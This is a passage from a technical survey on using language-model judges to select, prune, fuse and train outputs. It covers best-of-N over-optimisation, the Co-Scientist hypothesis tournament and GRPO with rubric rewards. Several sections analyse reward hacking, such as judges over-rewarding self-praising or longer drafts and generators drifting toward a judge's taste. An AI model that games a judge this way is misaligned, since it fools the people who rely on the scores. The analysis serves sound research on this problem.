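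The smallest test was the most relevant to a best-of-N search. It used 24 prompts, each with four candidates from the same generator. The correlation across all answers was 0.70, but recovery was only 2.2%. With so few prompts, the true recovery could be quite different, but the result is a reason not to rely on the overall correlation.

### Rare errors that win large searches

A best-of-100 search returns a draft from the top 1% by the judge's score about 63% of the time. A validation sample of 50 stories contains, on average, only 0.5 stories from that top 1%, so the judge could be badly wrong about such stories with almost no effect on its measured agreement with experts.

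Suppose a judge has an r of 0.76 but gives a score ten standard deviations above average to any draft that ends with a paragraph praising the story. About one draft in 1,000 ends this way, and these drafts are only average in quality. A validation sample of 100 stories has a 90% chance of containing none of them, but a search that picks the highest-scoring draft will select one whenever it appears.

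| Candidates (N) | Chance that a self-praising draft wins | Expected gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.16 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.72 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | almost 0 |

The search results improve up to a few hundred candidates, then fall back to where they started. The judge's average score keeps rising, so a developer who looks only at the scores would think the results were still improving.

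This kind of failure generally occurs when the judge's errors have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) simulated selection by adding random error to each candidate's true value and picking the highest total from up to 65,536 candidates. With normally distributed errors, the winner's true value kept rising as the number of candidates grew. With heavier-tailed errors it could fall back towards zero, and with errors from the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution it never rose significantly above zero.

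A judge that marks out of 10 can't give a score above 10, but a bad answer can still get a 10 and be chosen over a good one. For answers that are either right or wrong, Iyengar proves that as N grows, the chance that the winner is right approaches the share of right answers among those with the top score. If only 70% of the stories that get a 10 are good, a very large search has about a 70% chance of picking a good story, even if 90% of the stories that get a 9 are good.

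Some evidence suggests that judges are less accurate at selection than ordinary agreement tests indicate. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) reports that judges of research agents were less accurate when picking the one verified result from several candidates than when comparing it with a single alternative. Some drop is inevitable because the right candidate has to beat every rival. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a robot-control task in which raising the number of candidates from 5 to 75 increased the predicted reward while the true reward fell. Across all 60 cases, however, the rate of safe completion was slightly higher with 75 candidates than with one.

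### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings of thousands of outputs would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model as the "gold standard" for quality and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. They then searched for outputs that the smaller models rated highly and scored those outputs with the large one.

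They measured how far a search goes by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the distribution of winners differs from the generator's ordinary output. For best-of-N they used

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

This is 0 for one candidate, 3.6 for 100 and 10 for 60,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true gain fitted the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the judge. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain is 1.18 at 100 candidates, peaks at 1.25 at about 1,400, and is back down to 1.16 at 60,000. The decline is slow in this example, but everything spent beyond the first 100 candidates buys very little. Gao and colleagues chose the form from searches with up to 1,000 candidates and then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

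The first part of the formula, αd, resembles the normal model, because both d and m(N) grow roughly with the square root of log N. The second part, which makes quality fall, has no equivalent in the normal model. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the judge's errors on outputs unlike its training data. For example, a judge trained on answers where longer ones were better may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Larger judges, and judges trained on more comparisons, reached higher peaks.

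The KL formula assumes that drafts never repeat or tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives bounds on the actual divergence, which can be much smaller than the formula gives when the generator has only a few likely outputs. The difference probably matters little for long stories, because two drafts are rarely identical.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If a judge learned from M comparisons and the search may use a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

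√(min(log M, K))

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. Increasing K does not help if the judge has seen too few comparisons to tell the extra candidates apart, nor do more comparisons help if the search considers only a few candidates. Since K is close to log N, a judge trained on more data can support a larger search. Under these bounds, doubling the comparisons would justify about 1.4 to 2 times as many candidates.

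They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard, judges trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and searches with up to 8,192 candidates. For the smallest judge, the square root of log M, where M is the number of training comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain reached. Log M explained 99.0%, so the test hardly distinguishes between the two, but it does rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. More training data therefore helps only a little. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by about 40%.

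Both groups used a reward model in place of human readers, so their results don't show at what N people would stop preferring the winners. Prompted judges also have no value of M for the formula, because nobody trained them on a known number of comparisons for the task.

Khalaf and colleagues state a more general theorem, that as N grows the true quality of the winner either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. This holds for best-of-N if average quality changes direction at most once as the judge's score increases, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose stories are good only if the judge places them between the 50th and 60th percentiles or in the top 0.01%. The chance of selecting a good one rises from 10% at N = 1 to 11% at N = 2, falls to 0.6% at N = 10, and then climbs to 63% at N = 10,000. The condition is a reasonable assumption for many judges, but developers should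 check it before relying on a single peak.

### When a good candidate exists but the judge doesn't pick it

Coverage is the chance that the pool contains a good candidate, and selection is finding it. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calls the difference between coverage and the success rate after selection the identifiability gap. In one data set, a small model answered each of 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times. At least one answer was right for 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was right for only 45%.

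More sampling can't close this gap if the system picks the most common answer. Suppose a single sample from a model has a 30% chance of being right and a 50% chance of giving one particular wrong answer. With 1,000 samples, the right answer is almost certainly in the pool, but that wrong answer is almost certain to win the vote. Bay and Yearick found that the vote had mostly settled after about 64 samples.

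No two drafts of a story are the same, so there is no most common answer to choose, and selection depends entirely on the judge. The gap can still be measured as the difference in quality between the best draft in the pool and the one the judge picks. In the normal model, this is (1 − r) × m(N). For r = 0.35, it grows from 1.0 standard deviation with 10 candidates to 1.6 with 100 and 2.5 with 10,000, because the best draft improves faster than the selected one as the pool grows.

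Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, put coverage and judge error into one bound. With quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, the winner falls short of an ideal response by at most about

C/N + ε√N

C measures how rarely the generator produces ideal responses. If one draft in 10 is ideal, C is 10. ε is the judge's typical error on the generator's ordinary drafts, the square root of its mean squared error. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound for 10 candidates is above 1, so it guarantees nothing. The bound is 0.20 for 100 candidates and 0.33 for 1,000.

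The second term grows because a judge with a small average error can still be far off on a few drafts. A judge with an ε of 0.01 might be exactly right on 99% of drafts and wrong by 0.1 on the other 1%. If it overrates those few drafts, a best-of-100 search is likely to pick one of them. The bound describes the worst case, and a judge whose errors are spread evenly would do much better.

Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is about as good as any method can be when no ideal response is extremely rare for the generator. If one draft in 10 is ideal, for instance, the first term shrinks much faster than C/N. When some ideal responses are much rarer, best-of-N can be worse than the best possible method, even with the best N. Its shortfall is then of order ε^(2/3) instead of ε, or roughly 0.05 instead of 0.01 for the judge in the example.

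### Stopping early, discounting high scores and improving the judge

The simplest remedy is to stop increasing N before true quality peaks. HedgeTune, an algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues, estimates the best N from a sample of outputs with both judge scores and true quality. For stories, experts would have to supply the true quality, and the sample would need enough high-scoring drafts to show how true quality changes at the highest judge scores. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes choosing N separately for each prompt under a budget that covers both generating and judging. This makes sense if some prompts produce much more varied drafts than others.

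A second remedy is to trust very high scores less. Huang and colleagues' InferenceTimePessimism algorithm calculates a threshold from all the scores, then gives each draft above it a chance of selection proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. A parameter, β (unrelated to the β in Gao and colleagues' curve), controls how cautious the selection is. An extreme score therefore improves a draft's chance of selection but doesn't guarantee it.

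In the example with self-praising drafts, the method with β set to 0.1 would select one of these drafts about 9% of the time, however large the pool, and its expected gain would be about 1.29 standard deviations. Best-of-N gains more with 100 candidates (1.72) but almost nothing with 10,000. The β-based method is therefore most useful when the developer doesn't know at which pool size best-of-N gains the most, though choosing β well also requires some idea of how wrong the judge can be.

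Khalaf and colleagues also study a softer version of best-of-N, which selects drafts with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). Raising λ moves the choice from nearly random to nearly best-of-N. Softer selection helps with moderate errors, but a single enormous score still gets most of the probability unless λ is small.

The third remedy, improving the judge, is usually the one to try first. Raising r from 0.35 to 0.50 in a best-of-10 search adds as much quality as increasing the number of candidates from 10 to 44. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an example from software engineering, where a judge chose among the same candidate fixes with and without access to the code repository. Selection recovered 40% of the possible gain with access and 24% without it, although each judgment took longer with access.

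A higher r does not by itself make a large search safe. If the judge in the example improved from an r of 0.76 to 0.90 but still overrated self-praising drafts, its gain at 10,000 candidates would remain almost zero. A random validation sample will usually miss such errors, so the developer should run the search at the intended size and have experts compare the winners with ordinary drafts.

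## Experiments that scale inference with a judge

A search guided by a judge's scores will usually raise those scores even if the judge is poor, so an experiment has to show that something else improved too. Gan and colleagues ran one of the most detailed experiments of this kind on a task without a checkable answer. Each report their system writes consists of one chart and one written insight about it.

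### From a table of data to a scored report

The main data set lists papers from visualisation conferences. A language model reads the column names and a couple of rows, then writes several descriptions of the data, each with suggestions for analysis. From each description, a model proposes several charts, writes the code to draw them, and repairs the code if it fails. A filter drops charts that are empty or hard to read. The model then writes several insights about each remaining chart, and a judge scores every pair of chart and insight from 0 to 100. With five options at each of the three stages, one run produces up to 125 reports.

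The scores do separate very weak reports from strong ones. In one version of the search, the lowest-scoring report (33 points) noted that several keywords were about equally common and suggested that conference organisers plan panels on them. The highest-scoring report (84 points) identified a paper with about 3,700 citations in one database but only 400 in another, and advised researchers to consider both databases.

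### Choosing among three judge prompts

Gan and colleagues wrote three prompts for the judge. The easy one asked whether an insight was readable, relevant to the chart and in line with its trend. The moderate one asked about correctness, specificity and interpretive value. The harsh one also asked whether the insight was deep and had practical consequences, and told the judge to go through the evidence before scoring.

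To test how well each judge prompt agreed with people, the researchers sorted about 1,500 reports by each judge's scores and took the lowest, the highest and three evenly spaced in between. Four graduate students with experience in data visualisation then compared every pair among those five. The table shows the average Kendall's τ between the judge and a student, with the standard deviation across the four students.

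| Judge prompt | Conference papers | Medical insurance data |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.40 ± 0.24 | 0.55 ± 0.30 |
| Moderate | 0.45 ± 0.17 | 0.40 ± 0.00 |
| Harsh | 0.55 ± 0.30 | 0.65 ± 0.30 |

The judge with the harsh prompt agreed with the students most often on both data sets, but by very little. Each prompt had its own five reports, which make ten pairs, so the four students gave 40 verdicts on each set of five. On the conference papers, the harsh judge disagreed with 9 of the students' 40 verdicts, the moderate judge with 11 and the easy judge with 12. Some sets of reports may also have been easier to rank than others. With so few reports, the study can't establish which prompt is best.

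There is better evidence that the harsh judge was about as good as another student at ranking reports. On the conference papers, the students' Kendall's W of 0.59 implies an average Spearman's ρ of 0.45 between two students, while the judge's average ρ with a student was 0.60. But these reports differed widely in quality, so they were probably easier to rank than the similar ones that a search has to choose among.

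### Pruning at every stage

A run produces 125 reports, and most of them are wasted if they start from a poor description or a dull chart. Gan and colleagues therefore had separate judges rank the descriptions, the proposed charts and the insights, and discard the weakest at each stage. They used the saved model calls for more runs, so that every version of the search used about the same number of calls, between 2,554 and 2,624.

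| Kept at each stage | Runs | Finished reports | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 (no pruning) | 15 | 1,435 | 61.64 | 13.36 |
| 4 of 5 | 22 | 1,128 | 63.35 | 10.56 |
| 3 of 5 | 40 | 876 | 65.24 | 8.81 |
| 2 of 5 | 79 | 578 | 65.86 | 8.16 |
| 1 of 5 | 197 | 197 | 64.97 | 8.48 |

A run without pruning took about 171 calls, while a run that kept only one candidate at each stage took 13.

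In a smaller version of the experiment, the mean was 61.20 without pruning, 65.70 when the stage judges kept two of five, and 58.59 when the system kept two of five at random. Random pruning should leave the average roughly unchanged, so the spread of its means across the four pruning strengths, from 58.59 to 62.05, roughly shows how much results vary by chance. The gain from the stage judges is larger than that spread. It also appeared on five other data sets and with other pairings of generator and judge, so it is very unlikely to be chance.

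Pruning in the early stages evidently mattered. When the system pruned only the insights and kept every description and chart, the mean never rose above 62.60, probably because a dull chart rarely yields an interesting insight, even when the system picks the best of five.

On the conference papers, keeping one candidate did slightly worse than keeping two. Gan and colleagues suggest that the stage judges and the final judge rate different qualities highly, so strong pruning removes candidates that the final judge would have rated highly. However, keeping one gave the highest mean on four of the five other data sets and with all three other pairings of models, so the drop may be specific to the main set-up.

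### A higher average but the same best report

The students had checked a judge that ran on GPT-4o. For the large search, Gan and colleagues ran the harsh prompt and all the stage judges on GPT-4.1-nano, a much smaller model. The τ of 0.55 therefore applies to a different judge from the one that gave the score of 65.86. With the same generator, switching the judge from GPT-4.1-nano to a Qwen model raised the average unpruned score by about 10 points, more than twice the gain from pruning.

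Pruning also didn't raise the highest report score, which was 85.4 without pruning and 84.2 at the two strongest pruning levels. Anyone who wants a single report could run the search without pruning and take the highest-scoring one at no extra expense.

Even someone who wants hundreds of reports may not need to prune early. The search without pruning had already scored all 1,435 of its reports, so one could keep the best 578, the same number that the pruned search produced. If the scores followed a bell curve, those 578 would average about 74, well above the pruned search's 65.86. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because the real scores have a long tail of bad reports. The comparison also favors selection at the end, because the same judge picks and scores the reports. Still, selection at the end looks like a strong alternative to pruning, and the experiment's average over all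 finished reports does not account for it.

Pruning by stage makes more sense when finishing a candidate takes a lot of work. A chart and a paragraph take only a few model calls, but a system that writes a novel, or runs an experiment for each hypothesis, can't practically finish every candidate and then rank them.

Length affected the scores too. When Gan and colleagues asked for longer insights and pruned nothing, the mean score rose from 61.20 at about 85 tokens to 74.06 at about 223, roughly three times the gain from pruning. The insights kept by pruning were also slightly longer, at about 92 tokens when two of five candidates survived. If each extra token raised the score as much as it did between 85 and 130 tokens, the extra length explains about 0.7 of the 4.5 points gained by pruning. Longer insights may actually be better, since they have room for more evidence, but no person compared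 the short ones with the long ones.

Gan and colleagues had the four annotators compare finished reports from the five versions of the search. One set contained the lowest-scoring report from each version, another the middle ones, and a third the highest-scoring ones. In the table, agreement between annotators is the average Spearman's ρ implied by the reported Kendall's W.

| Reports compared | Judge with annotators (τ) | Annotators with one another (ρ) |
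|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Middle | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Highest-scoring | −0.15 | −0.17 |

The annotators agreed only about which reports were bad. Their disagreement about the highest-scoring reports can hardly be explained by the judge, because those reports all scored between 84.2 and 85.4. Gan and colleagues conclude that the best reports were comparably strong, but the annotators may also have wanted different things from a report, which would produce the same scores. In both cases, a more accurate judge might not help much with the best reports, because the annotators had no shared ranking of them.

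These comparisons do support the claim that pruning removes bad reports. When annotators compared the lowest-scoring reports from each search, they consistently preferred the one from the search with the strongest pruning. It had scored 47.5, against 11.3 for the one from the search without pruning. The worst of 197 reports will usually be better than the worst of 1,435 by chance, but if scores follow a bell curve, that would explain only about 8 points of the 36-point gap.

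People's preferences also don't prove that an insight is correct. Three of the four annotators preferred a report that attributed a steep fall in paper downloads since 2020 to researchers turning to open-access sources. If the chart plots downloads by year of publication, the fall could instead be due to newer papers having had less time to collect downloads. The judge's instructions limited it to what the chart showed, which made this alternative hard to detect.

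### Turning many candidates into one answer

Work at the information company Thomson Reuters suggests that choosing a good answer is harder than generating one in other fields as well. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model for law, tax and journalism, and summarises a comparison of search methods from *Test-Time Scaling in the Wild* (Romano, Raj and colleagues, 2026). The comparison gave each method the same number of tokens on open-ended tasks from several fields.

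The best candidate in the pool improved steadily as the pool grew. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) found the same for titles of scholarly papers and product reviews tailored to a particular writer. With up to 30 candidates, the best one's word overlap with the person's actual text grew roughly with the square root of log N, where N is the number of candidates, as the normal model predicts. The best of about 5 to 10 candidates beat a model trained for each user. But the selector in that test had access to the person's actual text, which a developer would not have.

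Without that advantage, most of the improvement is lost. In Romano and colleagues' comparison, selection by a reward model recovered about 15% of the gap in quality between an average candidate and the best one in the pool. In the normal model, this implies that the reward model's scores correlate with true quality at only about 0.15. Using reward models to score unfinished answers and steer the search made the results worse, because the candidates became too similar.

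Fusion did best, recovering about 40%. In fusion, a model reads all the candidates and writes a new answer that combines them. It needs no scores, but the result still depends on the model's judgment of what to keep.

Chen and colleagues used three candidates and one call to combine them, which they count as N = 4. This raised the scores of their model, Thomson-1.0-Large, by 1.42 to 8.77 points on all eight benchmarks they report. The biggest gain was on tax questions, from 44.04% to 52.81%. They then tried other values of N on five families of benchmarks. On four of the five, gains peaked at N = 4 and were flat or lower at N = 8. They attribute this to the extra candidates' content not reaching the final answer.

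Much of this work is easier to check than a story. For example, one of the eight scores is an average that includes multiple-choice law questions. Fusion can help on such tasks by comparing facts across candidates and dropping those that only one mentions. Whether it helps with fiction is an open question. Two drafts of a lighthouse story with different endings are harder to combine, and the result could easily be blander than either.

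Fusion also helped less once the model was better. It added 6.1 points on average to Qwen3.5-397B, the open model Chen and colleagues started from, and 2.0 points to their trained version. A single answer from the trained model scored slightly higher than the original model with fusion (71.9 against 71.2) and cost about a quarter as much per question. Developers who expect many questions may therefore do better to spend on training rather than fusion, if they have a reward worth training on.

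*CIPHER* (2026) reaches a similar view of selection for agents that do data science. It varied how the agents generated plans, how the system selected among them, how many it carried out and how it combined the results. Generating plans and combining results mattered more than the selection rule, and the paper advises devoting fewer resources to selecting plans. Selecting plans well could still be valuable, because a comparison of weak selectors would also find little difference between them.

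### When the candidates are nearly the same

The model that generates the answers can also be a bottleneck. In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, Ahmed and Elafifi (2026) argue that small models give a selector too little to choose from. They drew up to 64 answers to each of 250 prompts from three models with two or three billion parameters. To select an answer, they converted the answers into embeddings, grouped those with similar meanings, and returned the most typical answer in the largest group. They used an LLM judge only to score the selected answers.

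This kind of voting raised accuracy on 50 mathematics problems by 10 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model. On 120 open-ended prompts, such as requests for advice or creative writing, the best gain was 0.30 points on a ten-point scale. That figure overstates the gain because it is the highest of several results for different numbers of answers. For the main model in the main run, only the gain with all 64 answers (0.24 points) was clearly above zero.

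When the main model answered "Should I buy a horse?" 64 times, every answer opened the same way, and the answers differed mostly in which factors they listed. Across the open-ended prompts, the largest group of similar answers typically contained 97% of the answers, compared with 38% for the same model before it was trained to follow instructions. A larger model from the same family was just as uniform on the 20 prompts tested, so instruction training seems a more likely cause of the uniformity than model size.

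Raising the temperature makes a model's choice of words more random. At a temperature of 1.5 instead of 1.0, the answers varied more but were worse by 0.81 points on average. Voting recovered only 0.17 points, which left the result 0.64 points below a single answer at 1.0.

The judge in this study seems adequate. Over 99 answers, its scores correlated with the two authors' scores at 0.79, while the authors' scores correlated with each other at 0.73. But the authors chose answers that spanned the whole range of scores, so the check is weaker evidence that the judge can separate near-identical answers.

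Ahmed and Elafifi conclude that the samples, not the selection method, limit the results, but their evidence is incomplete. All the methods they tried, except a rule that picks the longest answer, are designed to pick the answer most typical of the pool. This is sensible in mathematics, where reaching the same number by different routes is evidence that it is right, but in creative writing the best answer may be the least typical. Scoring all 64 answers and comparing the best with the average would have settled the question. As Ahmed and Elafifi acknowledge, the grouping also treats answers with the same template as similar even when their details differ.

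The explanation is still plausible, and it fits LitBench's weak result with 64 generated stories per prompt. If it is right, developers should first try to generate drafts that are varied but still good, perhaps by giving each a different premise, before they try to improve the judge.

### A tournament of scientific hypotheses

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate search, built at Google on Gemini 2.0. A scientist writes a research goal in everyday language. One agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses, another reviews them, and a third runs a tournament. Each new hypothesis starts with an Elo rating of 1200 and gains or loses points as the judge compares it with others. The judge compares the highest-ranked hypotheses through simulated debates of several turns and gives the rest a single comparison,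 which takes less computation.

The system then uses the results to write new hypotheses. An agent improves, combines or simplifies the leading hypotheses, and others explore new directions. A revised hypothesis never replaces the original and has to win its own matches, so a bad revision can't eliminate a good idea. Another agent summarises why hypotheses won or lost, and the system adds this summary to the other agents' prompts.

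Gottweis and colleagues ran the system on 203 research goals and divided the hypotheses for each goal into ten groups by the order in which they appeared. Later groups had higher Elo ratings, both for the best hypothesis and for the average of the top ten, and the ratings showed no sign of levelling off on the 15 goals they studied more closely. They point out that the system does not optimise the Elo rating directly, but it does use the tournament's results as feedback, and the same tournament supplies the ratings. The higher ratings show that the system gets better at producing hypotheses that win its own matches, which could mean that the science is better or that the hypotheses more closely fit what the judge favours.

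Seven biomedical experts had written those 15 goals and supplied their best guess at a solution to each. Co-Scientist's answers eventually surpassed these guesses and the answers of several language models in Elo rating. Gottweis and colleagues also had four other model judges, two from OpenAI and two from Google, rank Co-Scientist's output against that of three language models. All four preferred Co-Scientist's output, so Gemini judges favoring Gemini's own text can't be the only reason it rated higher.

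The experts' preference was much less clear. On 11 of the goals, they ranked the outputs of the same four systems from 1 (best) to 4 without knowing which system had produced which output. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36. If the experts had ranked the outputs at random, each system would be expected to average 2.5, and a given system would average 2.36 or better nearly 40% of the time. Co-Scientist also had the highest average ratings for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09).

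Gottweis and colleagues say that the experts' preferences appear to agree with the Elo ratings but also, more safely, that the evaluation is too small for reliable conclusions. Even if the experts and the Elo ratings ranked the four systems in the same order, that would be weak evidence that the tournament can pick the best of one system's hypotheses.

Tests of individual agents give some idea of how good the judging was. When the reviewing agent assessed already published ideas, it gave them an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10 without web search and 2.38 with it. This strongly supports letting a judge of novelty look up earlier work. On difficult science questions with known answers, a right answer got a better review than a wrong one only about 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That test used Gemini 2.0 Flash, and current models would probably do much better.

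### Testing the hypotheses in the laboratory

Gottweis and colleagues then tested some of the hypotheses in the laboratory, which few studies of this kind do. The system looked for approved drugs that might also treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Oncologists read its 30 top-ranked candidates and chose five for testing on cancer cells. Three (binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin) inhibited the cells, and two had little or no effect.

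In a harder version, the system had to propose drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer. Experts again chose from its list, and one of the three drugs they tested, KIRA6, worked. It halved the growth of one line of leukaemia cells at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 nanomolar for non-cancerous control cells. Halving the growth of two other leukaemia lines took 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so the drug was more toxic to the control cells than to those two lines. The system also proposed seven drug combinations. Five of them had a stronger effect in one cell line than expected from the drugs' separate effects, and three did in another line.

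Experts selected three of the top-ranked biological targets for liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver. Drugs against two of them reduced fibrosis in small lab-grown models of liver tissue without poisoning the cells. One of these drugs, vorinostat, is already approved to treat a type of cancer.

These results show that the whole process, including the experts, can find hypotheses that pass a first experiment. They are much weaker evidence that the judge ranks hypotheses well. Experts chose which candidates to test, and nobody tested low-ranked hypotheses for comparison, so the same experts might have done as well with a random selection of the system's ideas. Success in a laboratory dish is also an early step in developing a treatment. Binimetinib had already shown limited benefit in a trial with patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment, although Co-Scientist proposed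 it for a different group.

The fairest test of the ranking was a question about bacteria, because experts had no part in choosing among the hypotheses. Researchers had discovered, but not yet published, how a certain kind of mobile DNA spreads between bacterial species. Co-Scientist was given the question and a little background, and the hypothesis its tournament ranked first matched their finding that this DNA uses the tails of different viruses to enter new hosts. This is one case, chosen by people who knew the answer, and a convincing test of the judge would need several dozen.

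Such a system can save time even if its ranking is imperfect. For the leukaemia study, a clinician spent less than an hour writing the goal and about three hours reviewing the results. If experts can read 30 candidates in an afternoon, the judge only has to place some good ones in the top 30.

### Selecting, revising, fusing and pruning compared

The methods differ most in what happens after the judge makes a mistake.

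| Method | What a wrong verdict does | Main obstacle | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting | Picks the wrong finished draft | Judge error among the top drafts | A complete draft for every candidate |
| Revising | Steers the next draft in the wrong direction | Errors build up and drafts drift toward the judge's taste | Rounds that must run one after another |
| Fusing | Puts weak material into the final answer | Distinctive drafts blend together | A call that reads every candidate |
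| Pruning by stage | Ends a good line of work early | Errors at different stages multiply | Extra judging at every stage |

In selecting, as *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) points out, a ranking error affects only the final choice. That makes selection the easiest method to repair, since the developer can keep the pool and run a better judge on it later. Its weakness is judge error in large pools, for which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives a worst case. If a judge wrongly accepts a bad answer with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of N bad answers is

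1 − (1 − p)^N

On hard exam questions with known answers, the judge accepted a wrong answer about 0.05% of the time, so the chance of at least one such mistake is 0.5% with 10 wrong answers and 4.9% with 100. A judge of stories will make such mistakes far more often. If it wrongly called 5% of poor drafts excellent, the chance of at least one mistake would be 40% with 10 poor drafts and over 99% with 100.

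When a search prunes or fuses candidates before it finishes, a mistake affects everything that follows. If the line of work leading to the best report has an 80% chance of surviving each of three cuts, it survives all three only 51% of the time. More runs can compensate for this, as they did for Gan and colleagues, who had enough compute for 79 runs instead of 15 when they kept two of five candidates. But if the stage judges all dislike the same unusual kind of chart, none of the 79 runs will produce a report about one.

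Revision has a similar problem, which can be harder to notice because each draft looks like an improvement on the last. For example, the edits that Skalnes and colleagues tested often satisfied a model-written rubric but did little to meet the experts' criteria. Co-Scientist keeps the original in competition with the revision, but this limits the damage from a bad revision only if the judge can tell which version is better.

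All four methods need varied candidates, and all except plain selection tend to reduce that variety. Pruning removes unusual candidates, fusion averages them, and revision toward one judge's preferences makes drafts alike. Co-Scientist has one agent that measures how similar the hypotheses are and another that deliberately writes hypotheses unlike the current leaders. Simpler systems can keep some variety by starting several separate runs that never share feedback.

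Judging also takes a noticeable share of the compute. In the search that kept two of five candidates, 522 of the 2,554 calls were used for pruning, before the final scores. A tournament with debates uses more compute per comparison, which is why Co-Scientist reserves long debates for its leading hypotheses. Fusing three candidates takes little compute, but the prompt grows with every draft, and a model may not be able to combine 20 long stories sensibly.

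Selection is also the easiest method for experts to audit, because they can read the winner next to a few losing drafts and say whether the judge chose well. A search that prunes early leaves its discarded candidates unfinished. To find out what the pruning lost, a developer would have to complete a random sample of them, then have experts read those reports alongside the survivors without knowing which were which.

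## Training a generator on a judge's scores

A wrong verdict in training changes how the generator writes from then on, whereas in a search it spoils at most one answer because the generator stays unchanged.

### The training loop

The usual method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm that trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero on mathematics. Here a judge, instead of a fixed rule, scores the group of outputs for each prompt, often 8 or 16 of them. Each score becomes an advantage:

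advantage = (score − group mean) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A cap limits how much each update can change the generator, and some developers add a penalty for differing too much from the original model. The updated generator then writes outputs for the next prompts.

Training uses only the score differences within a group of outputs for the same prompt. If a judge scores every lighthouse story a point too low, subtracting the group's mean score removes the error. But if a judge's scores mostly separate easy prompts from hard ones, the generator learns almost nothing from them. Therefore, as in best-of-N, only the correlation within a prompt matters.

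Training cannot distinguish between outputs with tied scores. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a group of eight in which six outputs score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0, so 15 of the 28 pairs are tied. The mean is 0.675 and the standard deviation is 0.263, which gives the six tied outputs an advantage of +0.47 each, the next output −0.28 and the last −2.56. Training moves the generator away from the worst output but treats the top six alike, even if one of them is much better than the rest. If all eight had scored 0.8, every advantage would be zero and the group would provide no learning signal.

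Finer scores break ties, but dividing by the standard deviation makes small differences count as much as large ones. If seven outputs score 0.80 and one scores 0.81, the higher one gets a normalized score of +2.65 and the others get −0.38, the same as if it had scored 1 and the others 0. Over thousands of groups, the effects of random noise roughly cancel, but those of a judge's slight bias toward ornate prose accumulate.

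### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric with several weighted criteria can give finer scores. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical questions and separately on about 20,000 scientific ones. Language models wrote a rubric for each question from a reference answer.

One question is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is to start with about 150. The rubric gives 5 points for applying the formula, 5 for recommending the lower dose and 4 for explaining why a full correction would be risky.

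The judge, GPT-4o-mini, either checked each criterion separately or read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating from 1 to 10. Training on the overall rating worked better. Compared with training on 1-to-10 ratings given without a rubric, it raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. These are relative gains, so the gains in percentage points are much smaller.

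GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so some of that gain may reflect the generator learning to write answers that this judge scores highly. The smaller gain on the multiple-choice questions is better evidence because those questions have an answer key.

Gunjal and colleagues also trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others, and the results show how much the rubric and the reference answer each contribute.

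| What the judge had in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Neither rubric nor reference answer | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model that had not seen the reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric by a model that had seen the reference | 35.9% |
| Rubric by people | 34.8% |

A reference answer and a rubric help about equally on their own, and a rubric based on the reference helps somewhat more. The weakest rubric scores 32.0% and the reference answer 31.7%, which is practically the same, though Gunjal and colleagues say the rubric is significantly better. Apparently the same set-up scores 35.9% in this comparison and 37.2% in another, so the model-written rubrics' lead over the human-written ones is probably also chance.

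In RubricBench, human-written rubrics were far better than those the judge models wrote for themselves without reference answers. The comparison suggests that a model can write a useful training rubric once someone supplies the knowledge that belongs in it, which is hard to do for an untested hypothesis.

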